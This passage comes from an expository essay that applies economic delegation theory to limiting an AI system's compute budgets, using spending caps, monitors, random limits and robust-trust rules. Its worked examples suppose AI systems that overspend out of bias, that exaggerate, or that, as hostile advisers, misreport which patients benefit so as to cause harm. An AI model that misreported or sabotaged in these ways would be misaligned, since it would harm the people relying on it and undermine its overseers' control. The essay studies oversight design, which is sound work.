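Under full discretion, the uncertainty would add 0.01 to the loss in every row. With the best cap, it adds about 0.007 when the mean bias is $100 but only 0.001 when the mean bias is $300. It adds less at a high mean bias because the cap is tight and already prevents much of the damage that an even higher bias could do. A system with a low mean bias has more freedom, so knowing how it will use that freedom matters more. Bergemann and colleagues conclude that lowering the mean bias makes reducing the uncertainty more valuable, and vice versa.

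In the last row, the uncertain system is slightly better for the developer than the predictable one. The cap limits the extra harm if the bias turns out to be $450, while the developer gets most of the benefit if it turns out to be $250. In the model, the uncertain system is better when the best cap is less than twice the mean bias.

A developer can still gain from finding out how its system works. The table compares two training methods with the same mean bias, but a developer that inspects a finished system learns which bias the system has and can adjust the cap. In the last row, the developer would set a cap of $750 for a $250 bias and $550 for a $450 bias, and its expected loss would fall from 0.0648 to 0.0613. Much interpretability research is inspection of this kind, and in this model it can't make the developer worse off.

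The planned cap can also change which training method is best. In one example from Bergemann and colleagues, further training lowers the mean bias but makes the result harder to predict. A developer that plans to give full discretion stops training at a mean bias of about $307, with a standard deviation of about $107. One that plans to use a cap trains for longer, until the mean is about $278 and the standard deviation about $197. Under the best cap for each, the system trained for longer has a loss of 0.054 and the other has a loss of 0.056.

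The difference is small, and full discretion isn't a serious alternative here, since it would lose 0.106 on the more predictable system, more than a fixed budget would lose. But the example shows that a developer who intends to deploy a system with limits shouldn't judge training methods by how the system behaves without them.

### A monitor that knows the bias

The developer might also use a second AI system to set the limit. Bergemann and colleagues consider a weak monitor that can't judge what a job merits but can tell how biased the main system is, perhaps by reading its reasoning. If the monitor shares the developer's preferences, it sets the limit the developer would have chosen if it knew the bias. In the running example, where the bias is either $0 or $400, this reduces the loss from 0.044 to 0.037.

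But the monitor may be biased too. Suppose it prefers to spend $100 more on every job than the job merits. It then caps the biased system at $800 instead of $600, and makes the unbiased system spend at least $200 on every job. The developer's loss is 0.045, slightly higher than with the $717 cap and no monitor. In this example, the monitor reduces the loss only if its bias is below about $90. A developer should therefore audit the monitor's preferences before relying on its information.

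A monitor that can set rewards as well as permissions could do much better. It could reduce the main system's reward for each dollar spent by just enough to make the system spend the amount the monitor prefers. The developer would then lose only the square of the monitor's own bias, or 0.01. This works only if the main system responds to the penalty exactly as the model assumes.

Bergemann and colleagues also design a set of reward schedules that removes even this loss. The developer doesn't need to know the monitor's bias, only a limit on how large it could be. Each schedule cancels one possible bias of the main system and rewards it for certain extreme actions. The main system takes these actions only if the monitor has chosen the wrong schedule, and the monitor dislikes them enough to choose the right one.

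This design is impractical for compute budgets. If the monitor's bias could be as large as $100, the two extreme actions would have to be a budget above $1,558 and a budget below −$558. The developer can't offer a negative budget, and permitting the high one would require giving up the $1,000 limit that made the decision safe to delegate.

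## Setting the limit without a shared or reliable prior

The caps in the last two sections depend on probabilities. The $800 cap for a $200 bias assumes that jobs of every size are equally common, and the $717 cap also assumes that biases of $0 and $400 are equally likely. Economists usually assume that both parties share such probabilities, and call them a "common prior". A developer that starts using an AI system for a new kind of work may have no such probabilities. Even if it does, the system may not share them, because it learned about the world from its training data.

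### What a common prior assumes

A shared, reliable prior involves several assumptions. The developer has reliable probabilities over states, so it knows how often jobs of each size come up. The agent starts from the same probabilities, and both sides know this. If the bias is uncertain, both sides also know how likely each possible bias is.

A cap requires much less agreement about probabilities. Once a fully informed agent has seen that a job merits $700, its choice under a given cap doesn't depend on how rare it thought such jobs were or what odds the developer gave to each bias. Only the developer's probabilities matter, because the developer uses them to set the cap.

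Advice is different, because the developer responds to a message by spending the average amount merited by the jobs it could describe. The system must know the developer's prior to predict that response. If the developer thinks all job sizes up to $1,000 are equally common, a system with a $200 bias can credibly call jobs of up to $100 "small". Suppose the developer instead thinks small jobs are more common, with frequency falling linearly to zero at $1,000. The average job then merits $333. For a job that merits almost nothing, the system wants about $200, which is closer to $333 than to zero, so it won't call even the smallest job small, and its advice carries no information. Under both priors, advice fails once the bias exceeds half the average job, which is $250 in the first case and $167 in the second.

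*Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) describes a related effect in a model of AI advice to voters. Better-informed people receive more informative and less slanted advice, and the slant matters most when a person's preferences and prior beliefs conflict.

Under a cap, the agent's own prior matters only if the agent has to work to learn what a job merits, because it must then decide whether to inspect the job before it knows. An agent convinced that nearly every job merits $500 has little reason to inspect one.

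| What the developer wants to set or use | Does it need the odds of each job size? | Do the agent's beliefs matter? | Does it need the odds of each bias? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best cap, bias known | yes | no | no |
| Best single cap, bias unknown | yes | no | yes |
| Advice, bias known | yes | yes, about the developer's prior | no |
| A gap that makes the agent inspect, bias known | yes | yes, about the jobs | no |

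A developer with the wrong prior will set the wrong cap. With a $200 bias and the falling pattern of job sizes, the best cap is $600 and the loss is 0.0328. A developer that wrongly believes all sizes are equally common sets the cap at $800 and loses 0.0357. The opposite mistake adds more to the loss. If all sizes are equally common, a developer that sets the cap at $600 loses 0.0400, compared with 0.0293 under the right cap. A developer that doubts its prior should therefore hesitate to use it to justify a very tight cap.

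### When different beliefs look like different preferences

Real systems rarely see exactly what a job merits. Suppose an inspection produces an estimate x with random error. Anyone who uses it sensibly will combine it with what they already believe about such jobs:

best guess = w·x + (1 − w)·m,

where m is the average job according to that person's prior and w is the weight on the evidence. If job sizes and inspection errors both follow bell curves, w is the variance of the job sizes divided by the sum of the two variances. With a standard deviation of $200 for the jobs and $100 for the errors, w is 0.8.

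Let the developer believe that the average job merits $300 and the system believe that it merits $800. They agree about everything else, including how bad it is to waste money. An inspection suggests that a job merits $400. The developer, seeing the same evidence, would conclude that it merits $380, while the system concludes that it merits $480. The gap is the same for every job:

b = (1 − w)(m of the system − m of the developer) = 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1.

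The system therefore spends $100 more than the developer would, even though their goals are the same. With squared losses, the developer can treat its own best guess of the state as the true state and set a cap in the usual way.

Unlike a gap in preferences, a gap in beliefs shrinks as the evidence improves. If a better inspection halves the error to $50, w rises to 0.94 and the gap shrinks to $29. If a cruder one doubles the error to $200, the gap grows to $250. A developer can test whether overspending comes from the prior or from a preference by letting the system inspect the same jobs briefly and then thoroughly. The thorough inspection should eliminate most of the overspending that comes from the prior, but not overspending that comes from a preference.

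The developer may also be the one who is wrong. Its preferences are the standard by definition, but whether the average job merits $300 or $800 is a question of fact. *Optimally Biased Expertise* (Ilinov, Matveenko and colleagues, 2022) cites a well-known result that people who start from a common prior cannot keep disagreeing once both know that they disagree, because each would treat the other's opinion as evidence and adjust. A developer should therefore raise its own estimate when the system's is higher if it assumes a common prior, but not if it thinks the system's prior is an accident of its training data. Records of past jobs can show which estimate is right, and showing them to the system may remove the overspending without retraining.

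A system's beliefs can also make it look as if it prefers to respond too little to the job. The system described earlier that prefers budgets between $375 and $625 behaves exactly like one that shares the developer's goals, expects $500 jobs and gives the evidence a weight of only 0.25. The same menu of two budgets helps in both cases. Ilinov and colleagues show for their own model that an observer who sees only how often an agent makes each choice cannot recover both its beliefs and its preferences. A spending audit cannot recover both either, unless the auditor also varies what the system knows.

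### When a different opinion is useful

Ilinov and colleagues find that a principal can gain from delegating to an agent whose prior differs from its own. The agent starts with no information and bears the cost of acquiring it, and the principal ignores that cost.

Suppose every job needs either a small run or a large one. The right choice is worth 1 to both the principal and the agent, and the wrong choice is worth 0. An agent that is 70% sure a job is large expects to be right 70% of the time if it guesses large, so learning the truth is worth 0.3 to it. Learning the truth is worth 0.5 to an agent that thinks the odds are even. The less certain agent is therefore more willing to investigate, which benefits the principal.

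If the agent can also choose what to investigate, its opinion affects which mistakes it guards against. An agent that expects large jobs concentrates on recognising those and neglects the small ones. Ilinov and colleagues assume that information costs the agent an amount proportional to the uncertainty it removes. If the principal thinks the chance of a large job is p, its ideal agent thinks the chance is

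√p / (√p + √(1 − p)).

For p = 0.7 this is about 0.60, and the answer doesn't depend on how expensive information is, provided that the agent finds some worth acquiring. At one such cost, their formulas give these results for a developer that believes 70% of jobs are large:

| The system's prior chance of a large job | Right choices on large jobs | Right choices on small jobs | Right choices overall |
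|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 95% | 44% | 80% |
| 60% | 89% | 67% | 82% |
| 50% | 80% | 80% | 80% |

The gain is two percentage points, and it is gone once the system thinks the odds are even. Ilinov and colleagues report that choosing an agent in this way can work as well as paying it according to its action, and typically works better than restricting its options. But the developer gets no such benefit from a system that already knows the state or one that inspects every job equally thoroughly. Creating the difference on purpose would also be awkward, because a developer that believes 70% of jobs are large would have to tell the system 60%, and the system could find out from the records that this was false.

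### A limit that needs no probabilities over jobs

A developer may know the AI's bias, and that jobs merit between $0 and $1,000, without knowing how common each size is. *Delegation without Priors* works out what the developer should permit if it uses minimax regret, which means choosing the option that minimizes the largest shortfall from the best possible result. The best possible loss is zero, so the regret on a job is its expected squared error. The developer therefore looks for the rule with the smallest expected squared error on its worst job.

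The fixed limit with the smallest worst-case regret is full discretion when the bias b is at most $500, and a budget of $500 for every job when the bias is larger. Full discretion has a worst-case regret of b², and the fixed budget has a worst-case regret of 0.25, which occurs on jobs that merit $0 or $1,000. No other fixed set does better, because the system overspends by b on any job where it gets exactly the amount it prefers. The developer can prevent this only by giving every job the same amount, or by making the system choose an amount so high that the error is even larger.

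However, an ordinary cap can do equally well. With a bias of $200, an $800 cap lets the system overspend by at most $200 and leaves no job more than $200 short. Its largest regret is 0.04, the same as under full discretion. The developer can therefore use the cap that would be best if all job sizes were equally common, and regret will not exceed 0.04 whatever the actual distribution of sizes.

A random limit can do better than any fixed one. In an example with a $500 bias, the developer draws a limit for each job. The budget is $250 with probability 1/3, and otherwise the system may choose any budget from $500 to $1,000.

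| The job merits | Error with the $250 budget | Error with the $500–$1,000 range | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $250 too much | $500 too much | 0.188 |
| $250 | none | $500 too much | 0.167 |
| $500 | $250 too little | $500 too much | 0.188 |
| $750 | $500 too little | $250 too much | 0.125 |
| $1,000 | $750 too little | none | 0.188 |

The low budget does badly on large jobs and the range does badly on small ones, so choosing between them at random keeps the expected loss on every job below 0.19, compared with a worst case of 0.25 for a fixed limit. With a known prior of the usual kind, randomizing gains the developer nothing, because it already knows how much weight to give small and large jobs.

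### The default, the gap and the range

The best random rule always permits one low amount, the default, and always forbids the amounts just above it. On some draws it also permits a range of higher amounts, and both ends of that range vary from draw to draw.

The size of the default follows from the system's incentives. Let s(θ) be the average amount the system spends on a job that merits θ, and v(θ) the variance of that amount. The system would like more than s, so it will be tempted to treat the job as slightly larger than it is. The only thing that can deter it is more variance on larger jobs, which both sides dislike. The variance must rise at the rate

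v′ = 2(θ + b − s)s′.

The developer's expected squared error is (s − θ)² + v, which therefore changes at the rate 2bs′ − 2(s − θ). The best rule keeps this error constant for jobs up to 1 − b, because if one job had a smaller error than the rest, the developer could use the slack to reduce the largest error. Setting the rate to zero gives s′ = (s − θ)/b. Jobs above 1 − b all face the same lottery, with an average of 1 − b/2. Working backwards from there to θ = 0, where there is no variance, gives the default:

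a₀ = b(1 − ½e^(1 − 1/b)).

On a job that merits nothing, the system is certain to spend the default, so the regret is a₀², the largest for any job.

The gap keeps the system at the default. With a $500 bias, the default is $408, but the system wants $500 even for a worthless job, so it would take $450 if that were available. The rule therefore forbids every amount between $408 and $592, which are equally far from $500. In general, for a default a₀ and a bias b, the gap runs from a₀ to 2b − a₀.

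| Bias | Default | Gap ends at | Largest regret, best fixed limit | Largest regret, best random limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | $198 | $202 | 0.0400 | 0.0393 |
| $300 | $285 | $315 | 0.0900 | 0.0815 |
| $400 | $355 | $445 | 0.1600 | 0.1263 |
| $500 | $408 | $592 | 0.2500 | 0.1665 |
| $600 | $446 | $754 | 0.2500 | 0.1989 |

At a bias of $200, this procedure lowers the worst typical error from $200 to $198, a difference too small for a developer to notice. At a bias of $500, it lowers that error from $500 to $408.

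Even then, the best rule can be hard to apply. With a $500 bias, it must sometimes allow more than $1,000, because amounts between the default and $1,000 cannot produce enough variance on the largest jobs. In the model, the developer can permit any amount, but a real account may have a hard $1,000 limit. Such an account can still use the simpler two-way lottery, whose largest regret is 0.1875. The developer must also prevent the system from repeatedly resubmitting a job to get a generous limit.

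*Delegation without Priors* describes a version that resembles an ordinary approval process. The developer draws and announces the lowest amount in the higher range. The system then either takes the default or applies for more. A lottery decides whether an application succeeds, and if it fails, the job gets the default. The system must see the announced amount before it applies, because otherwise it would weigh the average of the possible gambles and choose differently.

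The same rule works if the developer knows only that the bias is no larger than b, even if the bias depends on job size in some unknown way, so the developer doesn't need probabilities over biases either. If the bias is small on small jobs and grows quickly enough with job size, the best rule has no gap. It guarantees a range of low amounts and randomizes only the cap. In one such case from the paper, rescaled to dollars, the system wants $100 more than a job merits, plus another 50 cents for each dollar it merits.

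A little information about the jobs can change the shape of the rule again. The paper cites two studies in which the principal knows the average state but nothing else about its distribution, and the best rule is a plain interval or a lottery over intervals. A developer that has audited even a few dozen jobs has some idea of the average, which weakens the case for the gap.

### What the guarantee costs

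An obvious complaint about worst-case rules is that they sacrifice ordinary results to protect against cases that may never arise. The cost here is easy to calculate, by supposing that the developer adopts the random rule and all job sizes then turn out to be equally common:

| Bias | Rule | Largest regret | Average loss if all sizes are equally common |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | $800 cap | 0.0400 | 0.0293 |
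| $200 | best random limit | 0.0393 | 0.0379 |
| $500 | $500 for every job | 0.2500 | 0.0833 |
| $500 | best random limit | 0.1665 | 0.1457 |

With a $200 bias, the complaint is justified, because the random rule improves the guarantee by 0.0007 but raises the average loss by 0.0086. The plain cap is therefore the better choice for almost any developer. With a $500 bias, the random rule improves the guarantee substantially but also raises the average loss substantially, so the choice depends on how little the developer knows.

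The mathematics also gives the mix of jobs that the rule protects against. With a $500 bias, about 18% of the jobs in that mix merit nothing, 30% merit the full $1,000, and the rest merit less than $500. With a $200 bias, nearly all the jobs merit less than $800, and their frequency halves with each additional $139. An earlier section showed that at exactly this rate of decline, a small gap stops hurting a developer that knows its prior. A developer whose records look nothing like these mixes gives something up for protection it doesn't need.

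*Delegation without Priors* replies that the developer need not expect the worst case. The rule's guarantee holds whichever jobs arrive, which has some value to a developer that would otherwise have to invent a prior. Minimax regret also guards against too little discretion, so it can give an AI system more freedom than some priors would. A developer that thinks all job sizes are equally common prefers a fixed $500 budget to full discretion once the bias passes $289. A developer using minimax regret switches only at $500, because a fixed budget could be $500 wrong on every job.

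Ignorance about job sizes is usually temporary. Once a cap is in force, engineers can sample the jobs it limits and compare the average amount those jobs merit with the cap. The worst-case rules are most useful before the developer has such records, and where the range of possible amounts is narrow enough to make the worst case tolerable.

### An AI that may be a friend or an enemy

In the cases so far, the system has wanted a little too much of something the developer also values. In *Friend or Foe*, an AI that helps choose patients for treatment either shares the designer's goals or wants the opposite. Treating a patient who benefits is worth 1, treating one who doesn't is worth −1, and giving no treatment is worth 0. The designer knows the base rate, which is the share of patients who would benefit, but not how patients' other characteristics relate to whether they benefit.

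Checking the AI's claims against the base rate is not enough. An earlier version of *Friend or Foe* gives an example in which 40% of patients would benefit from treatment, and the AI sees a trait that splits patients into groups of 40% and 60%. In the worst case, the 40% group contains everyone who would benefit. A hostile AI can report that nobody in that group would benefit and that two thirds of the other group would. This matches the base rate, so the designer believes it and treats the 60% who gain nothing, for a payoff of −0.6.

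In the later version, the designer can use a quota as a safeguard. It fixes how many patients the AI treats but lets it choose which ones, much like the hiring caps Frankel has studied. A quota of 40% in the example above would limit the damage to −0.4. As a second safeguard, the designer can restrict what the AI can learn about patients.

Quotas alone don't improve the trade-off between the best and worst cases, though. If the AI's information is unrestricted, every increase in the best-case payoff lowers the worst-case payoff by the same amount, so a designer who gives the worst case more than half the weight should ignore the AI.

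Restricting the information changes this. Suppose the base rate is 4/9 and the designer gives the worst case a weight of 5/8. With unrestricted information and a quota of 4/9, the AI treats exactly the right patients or exactly the wrong ones, so the designer's score is

(5/8)(−4/9) + (3/8)(4/9) = −1/9.

Now suppose the designer provides only information that can never single out a group in which fewer than a third would benefit, though it may identify people who certainly would. The quota falls to 1/6, the largest share of patients whom such information could identify as certain to benefit. A friendly AI treats only people who benefit, for a payoff of 1/6. A hostile one treats a group in which a third benefit and two thirds don't, for a payoff of −1/18. The score is

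(5/8)(−1/18) + (3/8)(1/6) = 1/36.

The best-case gain is now three times the worst-case loss. The restriction works because it blocks only one kind of information. When treatment is unlikely to help, the AI is allowed to learn who would certainly benefit but not who would certainly be harmed. When treatment is likely to help, the designer should reverse this.

The AI is most useful where the base rate is close to 1/2, the point at which treating and not treating are equally good. Below that point, the designer protects itself by setting a minimum success rate for any group the AI can identify, and this minimum cannot exceed the base rate. A base rate of 10% therefore leaves little room for protection. The paper's formulas imply these limits for its three example groups:

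| Patients | Base rate | Weight on the worst case at which the designer should stop using the AI |
|---|---|---|
| aged 18–39 | 4/9 | 90% |
| aged 40–75 | 7/10 | 71% |
| over 75 | 1/10 | 56% |

A developer could apply this to a system that picks which failed jobs to rerun. It would fix the number of reruns and withhold any log data that identifies hopeless jobs too clearly. The hard part is knowing how much the remaining data could reveal. *Friend or Foe* lets the designer choose any bounds and leaves open how to derive them from actual data. The best case also assumes both a friendly AI and information as useful as the bounds allow, so the designer should use the 1/36 to compare designs and not expect to earn it on average.

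### Discounting extreme advice

A developer can limit how far it follows an AI system's advice even when it cannot control what the system knows. Dworczak and Smolin (2026), in *Robust Trust*, study an adviser that is truthful with a known probability and otherwise may send any message. The decision maker chooses the rule that does best against the most damaging messages. That rule always has what they call a trust region. The decision maker takes reports inside the region at face value and treats a more extreme report as if it lay on the region's edge.

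Suppose half the jobs merit $100 and half merit $900, the system can tell which is which, and there is an 80% chance that it is truthful. If it says a job is certainly large, the developer should act as if there were an 80% chance that the job is large and spend $740. If it says the job is certainly small, the developer should spend $260. The expected loss is at most 0.102, compared with 0.128 from following the reports literally and 0.160 from spending $500 on every job. If the chance that the system is truthful is 50% or less, the developer should ignore its reports.

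This differs from the earlier advice game, in which a biased system could report only vaguely, and more vaguely for larger jobs. Here the developer can take moderate reports at face value but discounts extreme ones. The developer also doesn't need to promise to follow this rule. Its response to each message is already the best one if the untruthful system does as much harm as it can, so the developer has no reason to break the rule later.

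The threshold is one half when there are only two possible states, but with more states it can be as low as one divided by their number. Suppose a job may have failed for any of ten equally likely reasons. Even if the system is truthful only 15% of the time, a hostile version cannot make all nine other answers look as likely as the one it reports. When the developer has only two possible actions and no information of its own, the best rule is generally to follow the system completely or not at all.

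Dworczak and Smolin assume that more probabilities are known than *Friend or Foe* does. Their decision maker knows how likely each state is, how good the adviser's information is and how likely the adviser is to be truthful. But it can also combine the advice with its own information, which it should never show to the adviser. A weight of 5/8 on the worst case would mean a 3/8 chance that the adviser is truthful, so a decision maker facing two states would ignore the adviser. The designer in *Friend or Foe*, by contrast, can still benefit at that weight because it limits the AI's information in advance.

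### Planning for an enemy that may not exist

Dworczak and Smolin's rule assumes that the system is hostile. This may seem a poor fit for a system that overspends on compute, since neither paper gives much reason to think such a system is hostile. Dworczak and Smolin assume hostility because misalignment can take several forms, the developer may not know which one it faces, and the assumption gives a guarantee that covers every form, including harmless ones.

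The example with $100 and $900 jobs shows when this guarantee helps. Suppose the untruthful system calls every job large instead of lying about everything. A developer that knew this would believe every report of a small job and spend $100 on it, and would spend $767 on each job the system called large. Its loss would be 0.053, compared with 0.064 under the cautious rule. But if the developer prepares for exaggeration and the system turns out to be hostile, the developer loses 0.116, compared with 0.102 under the cautious rule.

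Preparing for exaggeration therefore does better by 0.011 if the developer is right and worse by 0.013 if it is wrong. It is the better policy once the developer is more than about 55% sure that an untruthful system would exaggerate rather than sabotage. For a compute budget, an audit could easily justify that much confidence if it found steady overspending on jobs of every size and no sign of the system underfunding jobs that deserve money. It would justify much less confidence for a decision where the system has never had an opportunity to do serious harm.

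## Adjusting the limit when errors do not cost their square

Nearly every cap so far depends on the assumption that the loss from an error is the square of its size and is the same in both directions. A real developer may disagree with both parts of that assumption.

When errors are small, it is reasonable to measure the loss by the square of the error. At the best budget, one more dollar of compute returns exactly one dollar of value. The first dollar past that point still returns almost a dollar, so it wastes very little, and each further dollar wastes slightly more than the last. The total waste therefore grows roughly with the square of the overspend. This reasoning fails for large errors. Once extra compute returns nothing, every further dollar is entirely wasted, and a job with too little money to finish may produce nothing.

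Squared loss also simplifies the mathematics. A system unsure what a job merits adds its bias to its average estimate, so its choice rises linearly with that estimate. *Random Cap* (Jia, 2026) studies a principal that knows the average state but not how common each state is, and describes squared loss as mainly a way to keep the problem tractable. Under squared loss, a rule that involves chance affects both sides only through the mean and variance of the action, whereas under other losses the whole distribution may matter.

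Suppose one system is off by $100 on every job, too high half the time and too low the other half. Another gets 96% of jobs right and is off by $500 on the rest, equally often in each direction. Both have an average error of zero and, measuring errors in thousands of dollars, an average squared error of 0.01. If harm is proportional to the size of the error, the second system does a fifth as much harm as the first. If harm grows with the fourth power of the error, the second does 25 times as much.

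### What one more dollar on the cap does

With a known bias and jobs of every size equally common, the best cap doesn't depend on squares. Let ℓ(e) be the cost of an error of size e in either direction. Under a cap c, the system overspends by b on a share c − b of the jobs. On the rest, the errors run evenly from b too much to 1 − c too little. The developer's expected loss is

L(c) = (c − b)ℓ(b) + ∫₀ᵇ ℓ(e)de + ∫₀¹⁻ᶜ ℓ(e)de.

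Raising the cap c slightly adds a few jobs with the full overspend b and removes the same number with the largest shortfall, 1 − c. The slope of the loss is therefore ℓ(b) − ℓ(1 − c). If larger errors do more harm, this is zero only when 1 − c equals b, so the best cap for a $200 bias is $800 whether harm grows with the error, its square or its fourth power. Tanner proves the same result for symmetric losses that get steeper as the error grows.

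For such losses, a gap below the cap still hurts because it makes the errors more spread out. But gaps can help if the loss levels off as errors grow. Suppose the developer counts a budget as acceptable if it is within $100 of what the job merits, and all others as equally bad. With a $200 bias, 20% of jobs get an acceptable budget under the $800 cap, compared with 30% under a menu of just $400 and $800.

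### When overspending costs more than underspending

Now suppose that overspending costs k times as much as underspending by the same amount, and that losses are otherwise squared. The cap should again make the full overspend as costly as the largest shortfall:

kb² = (1 − c)², which gives c = 1 − b√k.

With a $200 bias and k equal to 4, the best cap falls from $800 to $600. These are the losses:

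| What the developer does | Both directions cost the same | Overspending costs four times as much |
|---|---|---|
| Sets the best fixed budget | 0.083 (at $500) | 0.148 (at $333) |
| Gives full discretion | 0.040 | 0.160 |
| Sets an $800 cap | 0.029 | 0.109 |
| Sets a $600 cap | 0.040 | 0.096 |

Full discretion was much better than a fixed budget when overspending and underspending were equally bad, but here it is slightly worse. Asking the system for advice doesn't help either. A developer that fears overspending responds to any vague message with a low budget, which gives the system more reason to exaggerate. Its advice now becomes uninformative at a bias of $167, down from $250.

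The formula holds for biases up to 1/(1 + √k), or $333 here. With a larger bias, the best limit is a fixed budget.

Underspending can also cost more than overspending, perhaps four times as much if a job that runs short loses customers. In that case, the best cap for the same $200 bias is $900.

A cap should equal the single budget that the developer would choose for all the jobs it binds on, a condition that Ball and Gao state for a class of payoffs that need not be quadratic. With symmetric squared losses, that budget is the average amount those jobs merit. The average is the wrong target when overspending is penalized four times as heavily as an equal shortfall. The $600 cap binds on jobs that merit $400 to $1,000, or $700 on average, so engineers who used the average would wrongly raise the cap. They should instead add up the overspending and the shortfalls on those jobs separately. The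 cap is right if the shortfalls total four times the overspending.

When overspending does more harm than underspending by the same amount, a developer needs to know how fast harm grows with the error, as well as how many times worse overspending is, to set the best cap. If harm grows with the error to the power n and overspending is k times as bad, the best cap for a known bias b is 1 − b·k^(1/n). With proportional harm and k equal to 4, a $200 overspend does as much harm as an $800 shortfall, so the best cap is only $200. The system wants at least that much for every job, so it has no discretion left. With fourth-power harm and the same k, a $283 shortfall does as much harm as the $200 overspend, and the best cap is $717.

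### How curvature matters when the bias is uncertain

If the developer doesn't know the bias, raising the cap slightly adds an overspend of uncertain size. The developer should compare the expected cost of that overspend with the cost of the largest shortfall:

ℓ(1 − c) = E[ℓ(b)].

Tanner's formula for a common cap implies that the best cap is 1 minus the bias whose loss equals the expected loss. This assumes that losses are again symmetric and that no possible bias exceeds the cap.

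Suppose the bias is equally likely to be $0 or $400. If harm is proportional to the error, only the average bias matters, so the cap is $800. If harm grows with the square of the error, the cap is $717, as before. If it grows with the fourth power, the cap is $664. As the power rises further, the cap approaches $600, which would be the right cap if the bias were known to be $400.

| Harm grows with | Best cap, bias $200, overspending four times as costly | Best cap, bias $0 or $400, both directions equally costly |
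|---|---|---|
| the error | $200 | $800 |
| its square | $600 | $717 |
| its fourth power | $717 | $664 |

A steeper loss loosens the cap in the middle column, where the developer knows the overspend, because it makes large shortfalls relatively worse. It tightens the cap in the last column because it gives more weight to the possible $400 overspend.

Using the wrong power is a moderate mistake here. If harm grows with the fourth power of the error, the loss is about 4% above the minimum with the $717 cap and about 18% above it with an $800 cap. Getting the asymmetry wrong can matter more. If harm grows with the square of the error and overspending does four times as much harm as underspending by the same amount, the best cap for this uncertain bias is $434.

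### When a cap is still the best kind of limit

These formulas give the best cap, but another set of permitted amounts might be better than any cap. Amador and Bagwell (2013), in *The Theory of Optimal Delegation with an Application to Tariff Caps*, ask when a single interval is best for payoffs that need not be quadratic. The agent's payoff is the action times the state, plus a term that depends only on the action. The principal's payoff can be almost any smooth function for which each further step away from the principal's preferred action lowers the payoff by at least as much as the last.

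The standard model fits this description. Apart from terms that the budget doesn't affect, the system's payoff is the developer's payoff plus a bonus of 2b for each unit it spends.

Amador and Bagwell's conditions for a cap amount to asking whether three changes would help the principal:

- Moving the cap slightly should bring no gain on average across the jobs it binds on.
- Offering one more amount above the cap, which only the agents with the largest jobs would take, should bring no gain.
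- Removing a narrow range of amounts below the cap should bring no gain.

As with squared losses, the third change is more likely to help if large jobs are rare or if the agent's bias shrinks as jobs get larger. With general losses, it is also more likely to help if scattered spending bothers the principal less than it bothers the agent. Amador and Bagwell measure this with the ratio of the two payoffs' curvatures, where curvature is how quickly the loss from each further dollar of error grows. Their general conditions are sufficient because they use the smallest value of this ratio across all states and actions. The conditions are also necessary for a family of payoffs that includes the usual quadratic ones.

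It is easy to check whether a cap is the best limit when the disagreement depends on the amount spent but not directly on the job, and the agent always wants to spend more than the principal does. In that case, a cap is best if it satisfies the first condition in the list and binds on some jobs but not all, larger jobs are at least as common as smaller ones, and the agent's payoff is never more than twice as curved as the principal's. *Delegation Theory and the Delegation of Tariff-Negotiation Authority* (Bagwell and Amador, 2019) finds that, for a small enough bias, it is enough for larger jobs to be at least as common as smaller ones.

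A developer might also want to allow exceptions that require a burdensome procedure, such as letting the system exceed its cap if it completes a long form. The economists call this money burning, because the procedure itself leaves both sides worse off. Their trade example has a close historical equivalent. From 1934, the US Congress let the president negotiate tariff cuts up to a set percentage. Some later renewals added "peril points", and a president who cut a tariff below one had to explain the decision to Congress. In the easy case, the best rule includes no such exceptions, provided that the agent's payoff is never more than twice as curved as the principal's. This result doesn't cover a form that tells the developer something useful about the job, since that form isn't pure waste.

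The theorem requires smooth payoffs, so it doesn't strictly cover proportional losses, which have a corner at zero, or the asymmetric squared loss, whose curvature changes abruptly there. Tanner's argument about scattered errors still rules out gaps below the cap for the asymmetric loss if jobs of every size are equally common and the system takes the permitted amount nearest to the one it wants.

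Jia considers constant bias a more restrictive assumption than quadratic loss. If the bias varies with the job, a random cap may no longer be the best rule in Jia's model, and the principal may need to randomise a minimum as well.

### Finding out what an error costs

Tanner, Jia, and Amador and Bagwell each derive a rule from assumptions about payoffs. None estimates those payoffs from the mistakes of an AI system in use, so a developer has to estimate them for the jobs it gives its own system.

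The developer can rerun a sample of finished jobs at $100 and $200 above and below the amounts they merited, and record how much value each error loses. Harm is roughly proportional to the error if doubling the error doubles the loss, and to the square of the error if the loss quadruples. Comparing the losses above and below the merited amounts gives an estimate of k.

The results may not fit any of the formulas. Suppose each dollar of overspending wastes a dollar, but any job with too little money fails at a fixed cost, regardless of the size of the shortfall. With a $200 bias, raising the cap slightly makes a few more jobs overspend by $200 and saves the same number from failure. If a failure costs $300, every increase up to $1,000 is worth making, so the best cap is $1,000. If a failure costs $150, the developer does best by giving every job a fixed budget of $150.

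In this example, a small change in the cost of failure can move the best limit from one extreme to the other. The $800 cap is a reasonable compromise while the developer is still finding out what a failure costs. It raises the average cost per job from $180 to $200 if a failure costs $300, and from $139 to $170 if a failure costs $150.

### Harm that the cap does not limit

A spending cap limits harm only if the harm depends on how much the system spends. A job that uses $5 of compute can run a script that deletes a customer's database, and lowering the cap from $800 to $600 would not prevent this.

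A cap on each job doesn't limit the total bill either. Suppose budgets vary around their average with a standard deviation of $72, as in the audit described earlier. If the errors on 1,000 jobs are independent, the total bill has a standard deviation of about $2,300. If a single fault shifts every budget by the same amount in the same direction, the standard deviation of the total is $72,000. The model adds up losses job by job, so it treats the two cases as equal. A developer that could not survive the larger overrun also needs a limit on total spending.

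Rare harm is hard to measure in an audit. Suppose one job in 10,000 causes $1 million of damage, for an average of $100 per job. An audit of 1,000 jobs will miss every harmful job about 90% of the time and estimate the average damage at zero. If it catches one, the estimate will be $1,000 per job. The audit can't produce an estimate close to $100, and the variance it measures will be just as misleading.

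For some kinds of harm, the average may not be finite. Suppose an error costs $1,000 with probability 1/2, $2,000 with probability 1/4, $4,000 with probability 1/8 and so on. Each possibility adds $500 to the expected cost, and the series never ends, so the expected cost is infinite. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) studies a learner facing harm that nobody can repair, where the expected regret from a single action can be infinite. Standard learning methods usually assume bounded rewards, which limits the harm from any one experiment. The paper drops that assumption and proves that some caution is necessary and that caution has limits. Its method lets the learner abstain from risky choices.

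### Actions that nobody can undo

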